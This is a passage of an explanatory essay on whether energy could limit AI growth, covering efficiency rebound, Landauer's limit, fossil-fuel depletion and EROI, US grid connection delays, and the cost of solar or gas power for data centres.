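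When a task becomes a thousand times more demanding, the increase cancels three years of tenfold annual savings. Agents also remove a limit on demand, because they can work around the clock unattended, whereas a person can read only so many chatbot replies in a day. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, growth would cancel a tenfold saving in less than four months.

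Efficiency gains cause some of the growth in demand. When they make a service cheaper, people use more of it, which is called the rebound effect. If the extra use is large enough to cancel the whole saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

Suppose an AI service handles a billion tasks a day at 1 Wh each, using 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) a day. If energy per task falls tenfold over a year while the number of tasks rises fifteenfold, the service will use 1.5 GWh a day, 50% more than before. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold that year, the number of tasks must have risen about fifteenfold, counting a harder task as several easy ones. The largest providers reported three times as many active users, so the average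 user would have needed to do about five times as much.

How much of that is rebound depends on what would have happened without the efficiency gain. If use would have stayed at a billion tasks, the gain should have saved 0.9 GWh a day. Consumption instead rose by 0.5 GWh, which put it 1.4 GWh above the level it should have reached. The rebound is therefore 1.4 ÷ 0.9, or 156%, and the gain increased total electricity use. If use would have grown fivefold anyway, because the models got better and more people heard of them, the service would have used 5 GWh a day without the gain. The gain should then have saved 4.5 GWh but actually saved 3.5 GWh, so the rebound is only 22%. Both cases fit the same electricity figures, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

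More efficient software should cause a larger rebound in demand than chips that merely draw less power. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimate that running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity. Halving its power draw would cut the combined cost by less than 5%, which would lead few people to use more AI. Software that gets twice as much work from the same chip halves the cost of a task.

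Developers also choose to use much of their efficiency gains on more powerful models. Spencer and Singh note that competition pushes companies to offer more powerful models than many tasks need. In a shortage, companies could free this wasted capacity by moving customers to smaller models and reserving the largest for work that needs them.

### The physical floor

Erasing information always releases some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum for one bit as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

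An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, which is 250 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during an operation. If each switch erased one bit at Landauer's limit, the operation would take 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses 500,000 times as much. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would need almost 40 years to close the gap.

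Conventional chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. A switch operating at the limit would be too unreliable to use, because heat would keep flipping it at random, and making it dependable takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Wires are a harder problem. The charge needed to fill a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007, so engineers have to save energy by making wires shorter or lowering the voltage. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but in tests of real circuits, going below about 0.2 volts wasted more energy through leaking current than it saved.

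Ho and colleagues put a range on each of these quantities and combined them in a simulation. Their central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, with a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, and the ends of the range around 2033 and 2043. Once chips reach the limit, doubling computing power would take twice the electricity. If AI's electricity demand kept growing at today's rate, it would approach the world's total supply in the same period.

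Reversible computers might allow larger efficiency gains. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a reversible computer would avoid erasing it by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Such machines have no known minimum energy use in classical physics, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016). AMD's commercial Piledriver processor (2012) used the idea to recycle energy in its clock circuit, which reduced its energy use by 24%. A fully reversible AI chip would need a very different design, and we can't count on having one by the 2030s.

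### Energy AI could save elsewhere

AI can also help other industries use less energy. In Brazil, for example, steelmakers use an AI tool that forecasts conditions inside a blast furnace, so operators burn less fuel per tonne of iron. The IEA estimates that spreading existing applications like this across whole sectors could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,700 TWh) a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. It projects that data centres will use between 700 and 1,700 TWh in 2035, so the potential saving is at least twice their total use.

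Companies would have to adopt these tools very widely within ten years to achieve this, and they are badly prepared. Energy firms name a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Only 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10–15% of its gas meters are smart meters. Many regulated utilities earn a return on the equipment they buy, so they have a reason to prefer new hardware to cheaper software that would do the same job. Most successes so far are individual projects.

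Even if the tools spread, some of the saving would be lost, because cheaper driving and heating would encourage people to drive and heat more. AI could also make the economy grow faster, and Spencer and Singh estimate that this would add 6 to 19 EJ to energy demand in 2035. The upper figure is larger than the whole potential saving. They consider both estimates too uncertain to include in the IEA's main scenarios, which do include the growth of data centres.

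Relying on these savings to keep AI supplied with power would be unwise. Much of the energy saved would be diesel, coal and gas in vehicles and factories, and saving those fuels would not shorten a data centre's wait for a grid connection. The savings also depend little on the largest AI models, because most of the tools are small, specialised systems that use a tiny fraction of a frontier language model's energy. Companies could keep installing them even if progress at the frontier stalled.

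## How dependent is the world on fossil fuels, and could depletion cut off AI's energy?

AI will need more electricity even if its chips and software keep improving at today's pace, and most of the world's electricity still comes from fossil fuels. These fuels are finite, and energy-descent writers expect their supply to shrink within decades, before other energy sources can replace them. The danger to AI depends on which fuel declines first, because data centres get far more of their electricity from coal and gas than from oil.

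### The fossil share of energy and electricity

Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's primary energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). MarketScale breaks this down into 201 exajoules (EJ) of oil, 166 EJ of coal and 151 EJ of gas. The IEA puts the fossil share at 80%, as Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* reports. The IEA's figure is lower mainly because its total also includes firewood and other solid bioenergy.

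Electricity depends less on fossil fuels and hardly at all on oil. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that coal supplied 34% of generation in 2025, gas 21%, and renewables and nuclear together 43%, which leaves about 2% for oil. *World*, a data page from the energy think tank Ember, gives the same total for fossil fuels, 57%. Ember's annual report, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), found that generation from fossil fuels other than coal and gas, mostly oil, fell by 12 TWh, or 1.4%. That implies about 845 TWh remained, less than 3% of the world's electricity.

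Data centres use a similar mix. In 2025 the IEA estimated that coal supplies about 30% of their electricity, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%. Coal provides nearly 70% in China, and gas provides more than 40% in the United States. Data centres burn oil mainly in backup diesel generators.

### Why 86% overstates what the world must replace

The Energy Institute counts all the heat in coal as primary energy, but only the electricity from a solar panel. If a coal plant wastes 60% of its fuel's energy, each unit of electricity it generates counts as 2.5 units of primary energy, while a unit from a solar panel counts as 1. Until 2024, as Evans and Nam explain, the institute's review corrected for this by counting wind and solar power as the fuel that fossil plants would have burned to generate the same electricity. Restoring that correction for wind, solar and hydropower, at 2.5 to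 1, would lower the fossil share for 2025 to about 79%.

Fossil fuels are also easier to replace than their energy content suggests, because much of that energy is lost as waste heat. In one analysis that Evans and Nam cite, 105 units of energy go into transport and 20 end up moving people or goods. An electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine, according to the Energy Institute's review.

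The fossil fuels burned in 2025 contained 518 EJ of energy, or about 144,000 TWh. If two-thirds escaped as waste heat, the rest did about 48,000 TWh of useful work. Supplying that much as electricity would take about one and a half times what all the world's power plants generate now. The requirement could be higher, because making hydrogen for steel or aviation wastes energy, or lower, because a heat pump delivers several units of heat for each unit of electricity. Either way, replacing fossil fuels with electricity would be a huge task, since electricity provides only about 22% of the energy final users consume today.

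### The case for depletion

Oil companies generally drill the best fields first. The remaining oil tends to be in smaller or deeper fields, farther offshore or trapped in shale, and it takes more money and energy to extract. CB predicts that less oil will be affordable each year, not that it will run out.

Good evidence supports part of this. According to the IEA, production of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, peaked in 2008. By the early 2020s, discoveries of conventional oil had fallen to their lowest level in about 70 years, and companies were extracting roughly three times as much as they found. US shale supplied most of the growth in oil production in the decade after the peak. But a shale well's output falls by about 90% within three years, so companies have to keep drilling to hold production steady.

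Oil also matters more than its share of energy suggests. Diesel and other oil products power nearly all mining trucks, long-distance lorries and cargo ships. These carry coal to power stations, copper ore to smelters and solar panels to the sites where they are installed. So a country needs oil to replace its fossil fuels, and would need the most oil just as it was becoming scarce.

Economists usually answer that high prices will bring in new supplies and substitutes, but CB argues that prices can't rise far enough for that. By some estimates, a recession follows once energy costs reach about 10% of GDP. Demand and prices then fall, and investors who paid for expensive wells or smelters lose money. On this view, oil prices swing between too high for consumers and too low for producers, and neither level lasts long enough to pay for a replacement. This is the long recession that CB predicts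 will dry up investment in AI.

### Net energy

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If a well delivers 10 units of energy and takes 1 unit to drill and run, its EROI is 10. One unit goes back into getting the next 10, which leaves 9 for everything else. In general,

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Net share | Gross output needed for 100 units of net energy |
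|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

A falling EROI does little harm at first. A drop from 20 to 10 reduces the share of energy left for other uses by 5 percentage points, while a drop from 5 to 2 reduces it by 30. Energy-descent writers therefore worry that oil production could look healthy when measured in barrels while the energy left for other uses was already shrinking.

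Published estimates of EROI differ widely. *Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy, Longaretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that producing oil takes 15.5% of the energy it contains, and projected that this share will reach half by 2050. A companion paper projected that the share for gas will rise from 6.7% to 24%. *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* (Brockway, Owen and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the EROI of all fossil fuels is about 30 when they leave the ground, but about 6 when people buy them as petrol or electricity, because refineries and power plants use or lose so much energy along the way.

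Solar power's energy return depends on how one counts the electricity it produces. Raugei, Fullana-i-Palmer and Fthenakis (2012), in *The energy return on energy investment (EROI) of photovoltaics*, found an EROI of 6 to 12 when they counted the electricity itself, and 19 to 38 when they counted the fuel a conventional power plant would have burned to make the same electricity.

In *Energy intensities, EROIs (energy returned on invested), and energy payback times*, Weißbach, Ruprecht and colleagues (2013) counted the energy needed for the storage and spare capacity that would let solar and wind power provide a steady supply. This lowered the return from German solar power to 1.6 units of energy for each unit invested, which is close to useless for an energy source. But a grid that combines sun, wind and hydropower across a large region needs much less storage than each source would need alone.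 Solar panels have also become cheaper and more efficient since these studies.

| Source of energy | EROI | Net share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, about 2020 | 6.5 | 85% | Delannoy and colleagues |
| Oil, 2050 | 2 | 50% | Delannoy and colleagues |
| Gas, about 2020 | 15 | 93% | Delannoy and colleagues |
| Gas, 2050 | 4.2 | 76% | Delannoy and colleagues |
| Fossil fuels, leaving the ground | 30 | 97% | Brockway and colleagues |
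| Fossil fuels, as delivered | 6 | 83% | Brockway and colleagues |
| Solar, electricity only | 6–12 | 83–92% | Raugei and colleagues |
| Solar in Germany, without and with storage | 3.9 and 1.6 | 74% and 38% | Weißbach and colleagues |
| Wind, without and with storage | 16 and 3.9 | 94% and 74% | Weißbach and colleagues |

CB argues that a complex society needs an EROI of at least 10 to 12. That threshold is hard to defend without saying where EROI is measured. If it applies to energy in the form people buy, the fossil-fuelled economy is already well below it by Brockway and colleagues' estimate, yet that economy is still growing.

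Net energy is a more serious problem for an energy source that is growing fast, because building it takes energy before it produces any. Suppose a solar panel lasts 30 years and has an EROI of 10, so that making it takes three years of its output. Solar generation rose by 636 TWh in 2025, according to Fulghum and colleagues, so making the panels for that increase would have taken about 1,900 TWh. That is more than two-thirds of all the solar electricity generated that year, so on these assumptions the solar industry returned little net energy in 2025. But 1,900 TWh is just over 1% of the world's primary energy, an amount the world can supply for as long as solar power keeps growing.

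### A model that predicts decline

Few models connect depletion to the economy. The best known is MEDEAS, which European researchers built with EU funding. It caps how much of each fuel the world can extract in a year and includes the energy needed to build renewables in total demand. When demand exceeds supply, the modeled economy shrinks, and damage from climate change shrinks it further.

The modellers ran it with both energy limits and climate damage, with each alone, and with neither. Income per person kept rising only in the run with neither. In the other three, it levelled off and then fell. CB points out that most models behind official climate scenarios resemble the run with no limits, because they assume one energy source can always replace another and do not model shortages of fuels or minerals.

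A commenter under CB's post, who works with such models professionally, thought MEDEAS had the opposite fault. The commenter argued that it barely represents supply and demand, fixes demand in advance and then calculates that supply can't meet it, and doesn't let recycling rates rise. CB accepted that these were important limits. David Denkenberger, who co-founded a charity that studies how to feed people after global disasters, also found the model too pessimistic about efficiency and the growth of renewables.

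The assumption about renewable growth is the easiest of these to check. Solar output grew by an average of 27% a year over the past decade and has doubled since 2022. A model that caps renewables at a low level will predict decline regardless of its other assumptions, so MEDEAS is better evidence of what would happen if renewables failed to replace fossil fuels than of whether they will fail.

### Failed dates and remaining reserves

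Geologists have often predicted the date of peak oil. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), Campbell and Laherrère expected conventional production to begin falling before 2010. They were roughly right about conventional oil, but shale and other sources more than made up the difference.

The dates in CB's 2022 post have proved less accurate. CB thought world oil production might never regain its level of November 2018, and noted that many US energy executives believed their country's output had peaked. World oil consumption instead reached a record 103 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. The United States produced 21.1 million barrels a day, up from about 17 million in 2019. Coal also set a record in 2025, though some analysts had thought it peaked in 2014.

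Coal and gas reserves matter more for AI than oil reserves do. BP estimated that the world's proved reserves at the end of 2020 equaled 54 years of production for oil, 49 for gas and 139 for coal. Supplies may last longer than this, because proved reserves include only what companies can profitably extract with current prices and technology. In 1980, the figure for oil was about 30 years. But the figures may also be too high, since several oil exporters sharply raised their stated reserves in the 1980s without matching discoveries. Production also normally peaks long before a resource is exhausted.

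Even so, data centres would need only a small share of the world's gas in the IEA's base case for 2030. If gas plants that turned half their fuel's energy into electricity powered every data centre, they would burn about 7 EJ a year, under 5% of the gas the world uses now. The much steeper trend projection for AI, 4,800 TWh in 2030, would take 35 EJ, or 23%. That would push up gas prices for everyone, but because AI was growing so fast, not because gas fields were running out.

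### Replacing oil

Vehicles can also switch away from oil. More than 20 million electric cars were sold in 2025, about one in four new cars, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* that electric vehicles displaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day that year. That is less than 2% of world oil consumption, but more than the growth in oil use during 2025. Lorries, ships and mining trucks are much further behind.

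In an emergency, countries could turn coal into liquid fuel for the vehicles that still need it. This wastes about half of the coal's energy and would be terrible for the climate, but it could keep mines and ports working while governments found something better.

Renewable energy is not scarce over the long run. Besides sunlight, a commenter in *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* counts 424 terawatts of wind and 47 of geothermal energy, together about 25 times what people use. Conventional nuclear power is more limited. The commenter estimates that uranium could supply 350,000 TWh of electricity, about 11 years of the world's current use. Reactors that breed new fuel or run on thorium could extend this.

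Official forecasters expect oil demand to stop growing before geology limits supply. In the IEA's 2025 outlook, the scenario that assumes governments carry out their stated policies has coal use at or near its peak, oil use peaking around 2030 and gas use peaking by 2035 (Evans and Nam, 2025). If governments add no new policies, oil use keeps rising until 2050, when a barrel costs more than $100, according to S&P Global. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 did not change the main scenarios much, and renewables become the largest energy source in the early 2040s (Evans, 2026).

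These scenarios are a weak test of the depletion argument because they assume that companies will find and fund enough oil to meet demand. If oil production does fall, prices can help identify the cause. Prices should be low if drivers have switched to electric cars, but depletion should keep them high for years even as companies drill more.

### What the energy-descent debate settled

CB's posts drew long and unusually productive replies, above all from the commenter who criticised MEDEAS. Several of the original claims did not survive.

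CB had doubted that heavy electric lorries would work. The commenter pointed out that Volvo was already selling them, and CB replied that their range and load were better than expected. CB still worried about how quickly manufacturers could build enough of them.

CB had also warned that, at current growth rates, people would use as much energy in the next 30 years as in the previous 10,000. The commenter showed that energy use had grown by only about 1.7% a year this century, and CB withdrew the claim as an exaggeration.

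The posts relied on an estimate by the Geological Survey of Finland of what it would take to replace fossil fuels. The agency assumed that a renewable grid would need about a month of battery storage to get through winter. Another reader argued that power companies could build surplus solar and wind farms and manage with about two days of storage, which would cut the batteries needed by a factor of 15. CB agreed that this weakened the case.

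They made less progress on whether an economy can grow with less energy. CB conceded that the main paper cited as evidence that energy drives growth was not peer reviewed, and that growth probably also drives energy use. But CB was right that the world economy has never grown for long while its energy use fell. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, the world economy grew by 3.1% that year and energy demand by 1.3%, because the energy needed per dollar of output fell by nearly 2%. If that improvement continued, energy supply would have to shrink by about 2% a year before the economy stopped growing. A study for France's defence ministry forecast a 10–20% fall in the European Union's oil supply over the 2030s, or 1–2% a year. That would be painful, but it would affect only oil and be much slower than the collapse some energy-descent writers fear.

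The commenter also asked for a historical case in which a shortage of materials caused more than a temporary slowdown. CB offered Cuba and North Korea, which lost about half of their oil when their supplier, the Soviet Union, collapsed. In North Korea, hundreds of thousands of people died. These cases show how much harm a sudden loss of oil can do, but depletion happens over decades, which gives people time to respond.

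CB asked how long it would take to move lorries, ships, steel, cement and fertiliser from under 1% renewable energy to 70%, and whether shortages would hold back the economy in the meantime, but never got a full answer. The commenter cited studies showing that a mostly renewable grid is feasible, and scenarios in which renewables supply more than 70% of energy soon after 2040. But those scenarios assume strong climate policy, and many never reach 70% electrification. The commenter also declined to judge whether banks could survive a long recession, which was the part of CB's argument that mattered most for AI.

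CB has since become more optimistic about renewables, and now worries less about 2050 than about disruptions during the changeover.

### Within ten years, and within fifty

Depletion is very unlikely to stall AI by the mid-2030s. Data centres need coal and gas much more than oil, and the world has decades of both. Even in the pessimistic projection by Delannoy and colleagues, three-quarters of the energy in gas is left in 2050 after subtracting the energy used to produce it. AI companies could also pay a lot more for power. Five years of electricity for an H100 chip costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 18%. The fuel to ship chips is a trivial expense because they are light and extremely valuable.

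An oil shortage could still hurt AI through the wider economy. A severe recession could cut investment for several years, as the oil shocks of the 1970s did in many industries. That would delay AI, but a stall would require the shortage to last a decade or more while coal, gas and electric vehicles all failed to relieve it.

Over fifty years, depletion is a constraint on oil and probably on gas. At today's rates, the world would use up most of its current proved reserves of both by the 2070s, and the remaining deposits would take more energy to extract. Societies will have to replace most of this energy whether or not they care about the climate.

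Renewables have time to replace fossil fuels. Replacing the 48,000 TWh of useful work that fossil fuels do today would take about 17 times the solar electricity generated in 2025. If solar output grew by 10% a year, little more than a third of its recent rate, it would reach that level in about 30 years, though growing demand would add some years. Depletion could therefore cut off AI's energy within fifty years only if the growth of renewables slowed drastically and stayed slow for decades, and nuclear power and coal did not fill the gap.

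## Can power be built fast enough, and can renewables supply it?

The world has enough coal, gas and sunlight to run AI for decades, but data centre developers in the United States now wait years for electricity. A data centre needs power at a particular site by a particular date. The power plants, transmission lines and transformers needed to supply it are all in short supply, as is permission to connect to the grid.

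### Why a site can lack power where energy is plentiful

When xAI opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, the local grid could supply only 8 MW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The company brought in 422 MW of gas turbines and ran partly off-grid for months while it waited for a bigger connection. Gas was plentiful, but the local wires and substations could not carry enough power.

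Grid operators have to keep supply and demand equal every second, so they study each large power plant or data centre before connecting it. They simulate the grid at peak demand with the new project added, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate what the upgrades would cost. If the developer agrees to go ahead, the operator plans the physical connection and the utility starts building. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

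Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers apply at several sites and keep the best one. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests from large users by mid-2024, 68% of which came from applicants without control of the land. Nationally, developers have withdrawn 72% of connection requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back, because it had assumed that the withdrawn project's upgrades would go ahead. A new study raised one 242 MW wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

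Even a signed grid connection agreement doesn't guarantee that a power plant will be built. PJM, the largest US grid, serves an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. Since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that had full connection agreements, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or financing.

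Power lines also limit which plants can serve a site. When a line is full, the operator has to run an expensive plant near the customers while a cheaper one at the other end sits idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before. New long-distance lines would help, but Ontiveros and colleagues don't expect a major build-out until the 2030s.

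Long waits for equipment also delay new power plants. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again for users. Buyers now wait three to four years for the large transformers that connect a power plant, and about as long for gas turbines. The normal wait was 18 months. The IEA estimates two to three years for transformers and five for turbines, according to the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*. A gas plant that once took about two years to develop now takes at least four.

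Turbine makers could expand faster, but an earlier boom ended badly for them. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, in a boom partly driven by forecasts of the internet's electricity use. Orders then collapsed, and between 2017 and 2022 its output fell below 10 GW a year. GE now plans to make 24 GW a year, which would only restore its level of a decade ago. Four suppliers make nearly all Western turbine blades, which need extremely precise machining and specialized nickel alloys. These suppliers would lose the most if they built new factories and AI spending then crashed.

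### How much spare capacity the US grid has

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US grid's spare capacity was already close to zero in June 2026 and will turn negative by 2027. They calculate it for each region as

headroom = firm supply − peak demand − required reserves

Firm supply, or firm capacity, is the output that planners can count on when the grid is most strained. It is lower than the rated output of the region's power plants, because some gas plants are broken down at any given time and solar panels produce nothing after dark. Reserves cover unexpected failures and unusually hot or cold weather. PJM sets its reserves so that it should run short only about once in ten years.

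PJM has already fallen below this standard. In its auction for 2027–28, it secured 134.5 GW of firm supply, about 6.5 GW less than it needed. Its reserve margin was 14.4%, against a target of 20%.

The shortfall grows because supply is rising much more slowly than demand. The United States adds barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect annual additions to pass 20 GW by the end of the decade. That would add about 90 GW between 2026 and 2030, while they forecast 235 GW of new data centres. Factories and households will also need some of the new capacity.

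A region with negative headroom has less protection against shortages than its planners want, and connecting another large data centre would make shortages more likely. That doesn't mean it will have blackouts, and regulators, who choose the reserve target, could lower it. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to the industry that benefits from onsite power, but others have reached similar conclusions. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, expects 13 of its 23 assessment areas to face shortfalls within a decade, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts that it will be unable to meet demand in summer 2028.

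Demand is the bigger uncertainty. Lovins (2025), a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, recalls that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. That claim was far too high, and Lovins fears that utilities will again spend far too much on power plants. If AI demand falls short of the forecasts, the power shortage will be smaller and less likely to stall AI.

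### Why a gigawatt of solar adds less than a gigawatt

Planners measure a plant's firm capacity by how much extra demand the grid could reliably serve with that plant connected. A solar plant's firm capacity depends on how much solar the grid already has, because all the panels in a region produce at about the same time.

Suppose demand on a summer day is 100 GW at 5 p.m. and 92 GW at 8 p.m., after sunset. Every 10 GW of solar panels produces 6 GW at 5 p.m. and nothing at 8 p.m. Other power plants have to supply the rest:

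| Solar installed | Needed from other plants at 5 p.m. | Needed at 8 p.m. | Highest need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 GW | 100 GW | 92 GW | 100 GW |
| 10 GW | 94 GW | 92 GW | 94 GW |
| 20 GW | 88 GW | 92 GW | 92 GW |
| 30 GW | 82 GW | 92 GW | 92 GW |

The first 10 GW of solar panels reduces the need for other power plants by 6 GW, the next 10 GW reduces it by only 2 GW, and the last 10 GW does not reduce it at all. The last panels still save fuel during the day, but they don't help the grid supply a data centre at night.

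The same effect appears in Texas power prices. The state's maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Over the same period, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour of the day. In some congested parts of the state, planners now give new solar no credit when calculating how much firm capacity they need.

Batteries can move midday power to the evening. Works in Progress reports that Texas went from almost no batteries in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025. But batteries also lose value as more are built. A 1 GW battery that lasts four hours can supply its full gigawatt throughout a four-hour shortage. Once a grid has enough of these, the remaining danger comes from longer shortages, and over eight hours the same battery can supply only half a gigawatt. Longer-lasting batteries solve that problem, but their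 value eventually starts to fall as well.

This is why the United States can add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year but gain little firm capacity. New gas plants won't make up the difference soon, because Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add less than 10 GW of them in each of 2026 and 2027.

### Running a 1 GW data centre on sunlight

A developer could avoid the grid by building a solar farm with enough batteries to last the night. A data centre that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. In a sunny part of Texas, fixed panels average about 20% of their rated output over the year, so 5 GW of panels would generate 24 GWh on an average day. The panels could run the data centre directly for about eight hours. Batteries would have to supply the other 16 GWh, so the site would need about 18 GWh of storage to leave a little spare capacity. Because charging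 and discharging wastes roughly a tenth of the stored energy and some days are cloudy, 6 GW of panels would be safer.

Bright sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a good panel converts 22% of it. The panels alone would therefore cover about 27 square kilometres. With gaps between the rows, the solar farm would need 70 to 100 square kilometres, more than the area of Manhattan.

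At rough American prices of $1 per watt for installed solar and $200 per kilowatt-hour for installed batteries, the solar array would cost $6 billion and the batteries $3.6 billion. Bare panels are only a small part of the solar cost, most of which goes on frames, wiring, inverters and labour. At $0.60 per watt and $100 per kilowatt-hour, closer to what Chinese builders pay, the total would fall from $9.6 billion to $5.4 billion.

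A gas plant for an off-grid data centre costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). That price includes some extra capacity for cooling, so a plant for a site that draws 1 GW in total would cost slightly less. If the generators turned 38% of the gas's energy into electricity and gas cost $3.50 per million British thermal units, the fuel would cost about $280 million a year.

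| For a steady 1 GW | Solar and batteries | Onsite gas |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 6 GW of panels, 18 GWh of batteries | 1.3–1.7 GW of generators |
| Cost to build | $9.6 billion | about $5 billion |
| Fuel over 20 years | none | $5.5 billion |
| Total before interest and repairs | $9.6 billion | $10.5 billion |

The totals are close, but gas has the advantage when the owner borrows money, because fuel payments are spread over time. The solar design would also fail during a run of cloudy winter days, since its batteries hold only 18 hours of supply. Adding 1 GW of backup gas generators would cost about another $2 billion. The developer would then pay about $6.6 billion more up front than for gas alone. That is roughly 15% of the data centre's $45 billion price, which is expensive but affordable for companies building at that scale.

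Off-grid solar also has a safety problem that can be fixed by spending more, though few people have experience with it. In a short circuit, engines and turbines put out five to ten times their normal current, and breakers detect the surge and cut the power. Electronics limit solar panels and batteries to about 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, which ordinary breakers can miss. A site without engines therefore needs more sophisticated inverters and extra spinning machines called synchronous condensers.

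Since June 2025, the data-centre developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, compared with an average of 99.93% for the US grid. Over a year, those rates correspond to about 70 hours and 6 hours without power. Some AI companies would accept the lower availability. Meta designs many of its AI data centres for 99% availability and leaves out the backup generators.

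The pace of construction is a harder limit. If the United States adds a little over 20 GW of solar capacity a year, a 1 GW data centre would take nearly 30% of that. Powering all the data centres that SemiAnalysis expects in 2030 this way would take about 500 GW of panels in that year alone. Solar can power individual data centres and supply a growing share of grid electricity, but American builders could not expand it fast enough to power all the expected data centres by 2030.

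### Can developers buy their way out?

The strongest dissent from the bottleneck view is Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at US prices. The chip rents for roughly $2 an hour, or more than $15,000 a year, so electricity accounts for less than 7% of the rent.

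Delaying a data centre costs much more than paying extra for power. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI chips earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400 MW data centre six months early is worth at least $2 billion. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that selling a leading model's answers can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which would pay for a $5 billion power plant in less than three weeks. That figure applies only to chips that serve paying customers, and developers use many of theirs for research. Even a tenth of that revenue would pay for the plant in about six months.

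When the supply of turbines is fixed, a higher bid only moves one buyer ahead of another. In the resale market, one buyer paid 16% above the fixed price for an earlier delivery, or 46% with all costs included. This still favors AI developers, because a stall would require other users to outbid them, and so far AI developers are outbidding other users.

High prices have also brought in new supply. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data-centre power in 2025 and 22 a year later. Many of them make piston engines, which need fewer exotic metals than turbines. INNIO, an Austrian engine maker, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level.

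The argument is weaker for smaller companies. Cloud providers that rent out AI chips have thinner profits than Nvidia or the chipmakers, and some are financially shaky. Epoch AI thinks an energy crunch that raised their total costs by 10–20% could end some of their projects. Larger companies might then buy the chips.

Developers could also get more out of the existing grid by using less power at the busiest times. Utilities build for a few peak hours a year, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. A Duke University report, described by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that roughly 100 GW of new demand could connect in the near term without new power plants or lines. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 GW if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year.

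This would be by far the cheapest solution, and it would remove much of the shortage that Ontiveros and colleagues predict. They agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts but expect contracts and regulations to slow its adoption. A data centre's owner may have promised customers constant service, and a grid operator needs to be sure the site will cut its demand during a heat wave. Texas has begun to write flexible connections into its rules. A 150 MW data centre there could connect early if it let the grid operator reduce its supply to 100 MW whenever nearby lines were overloaded.

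### Onsite gas

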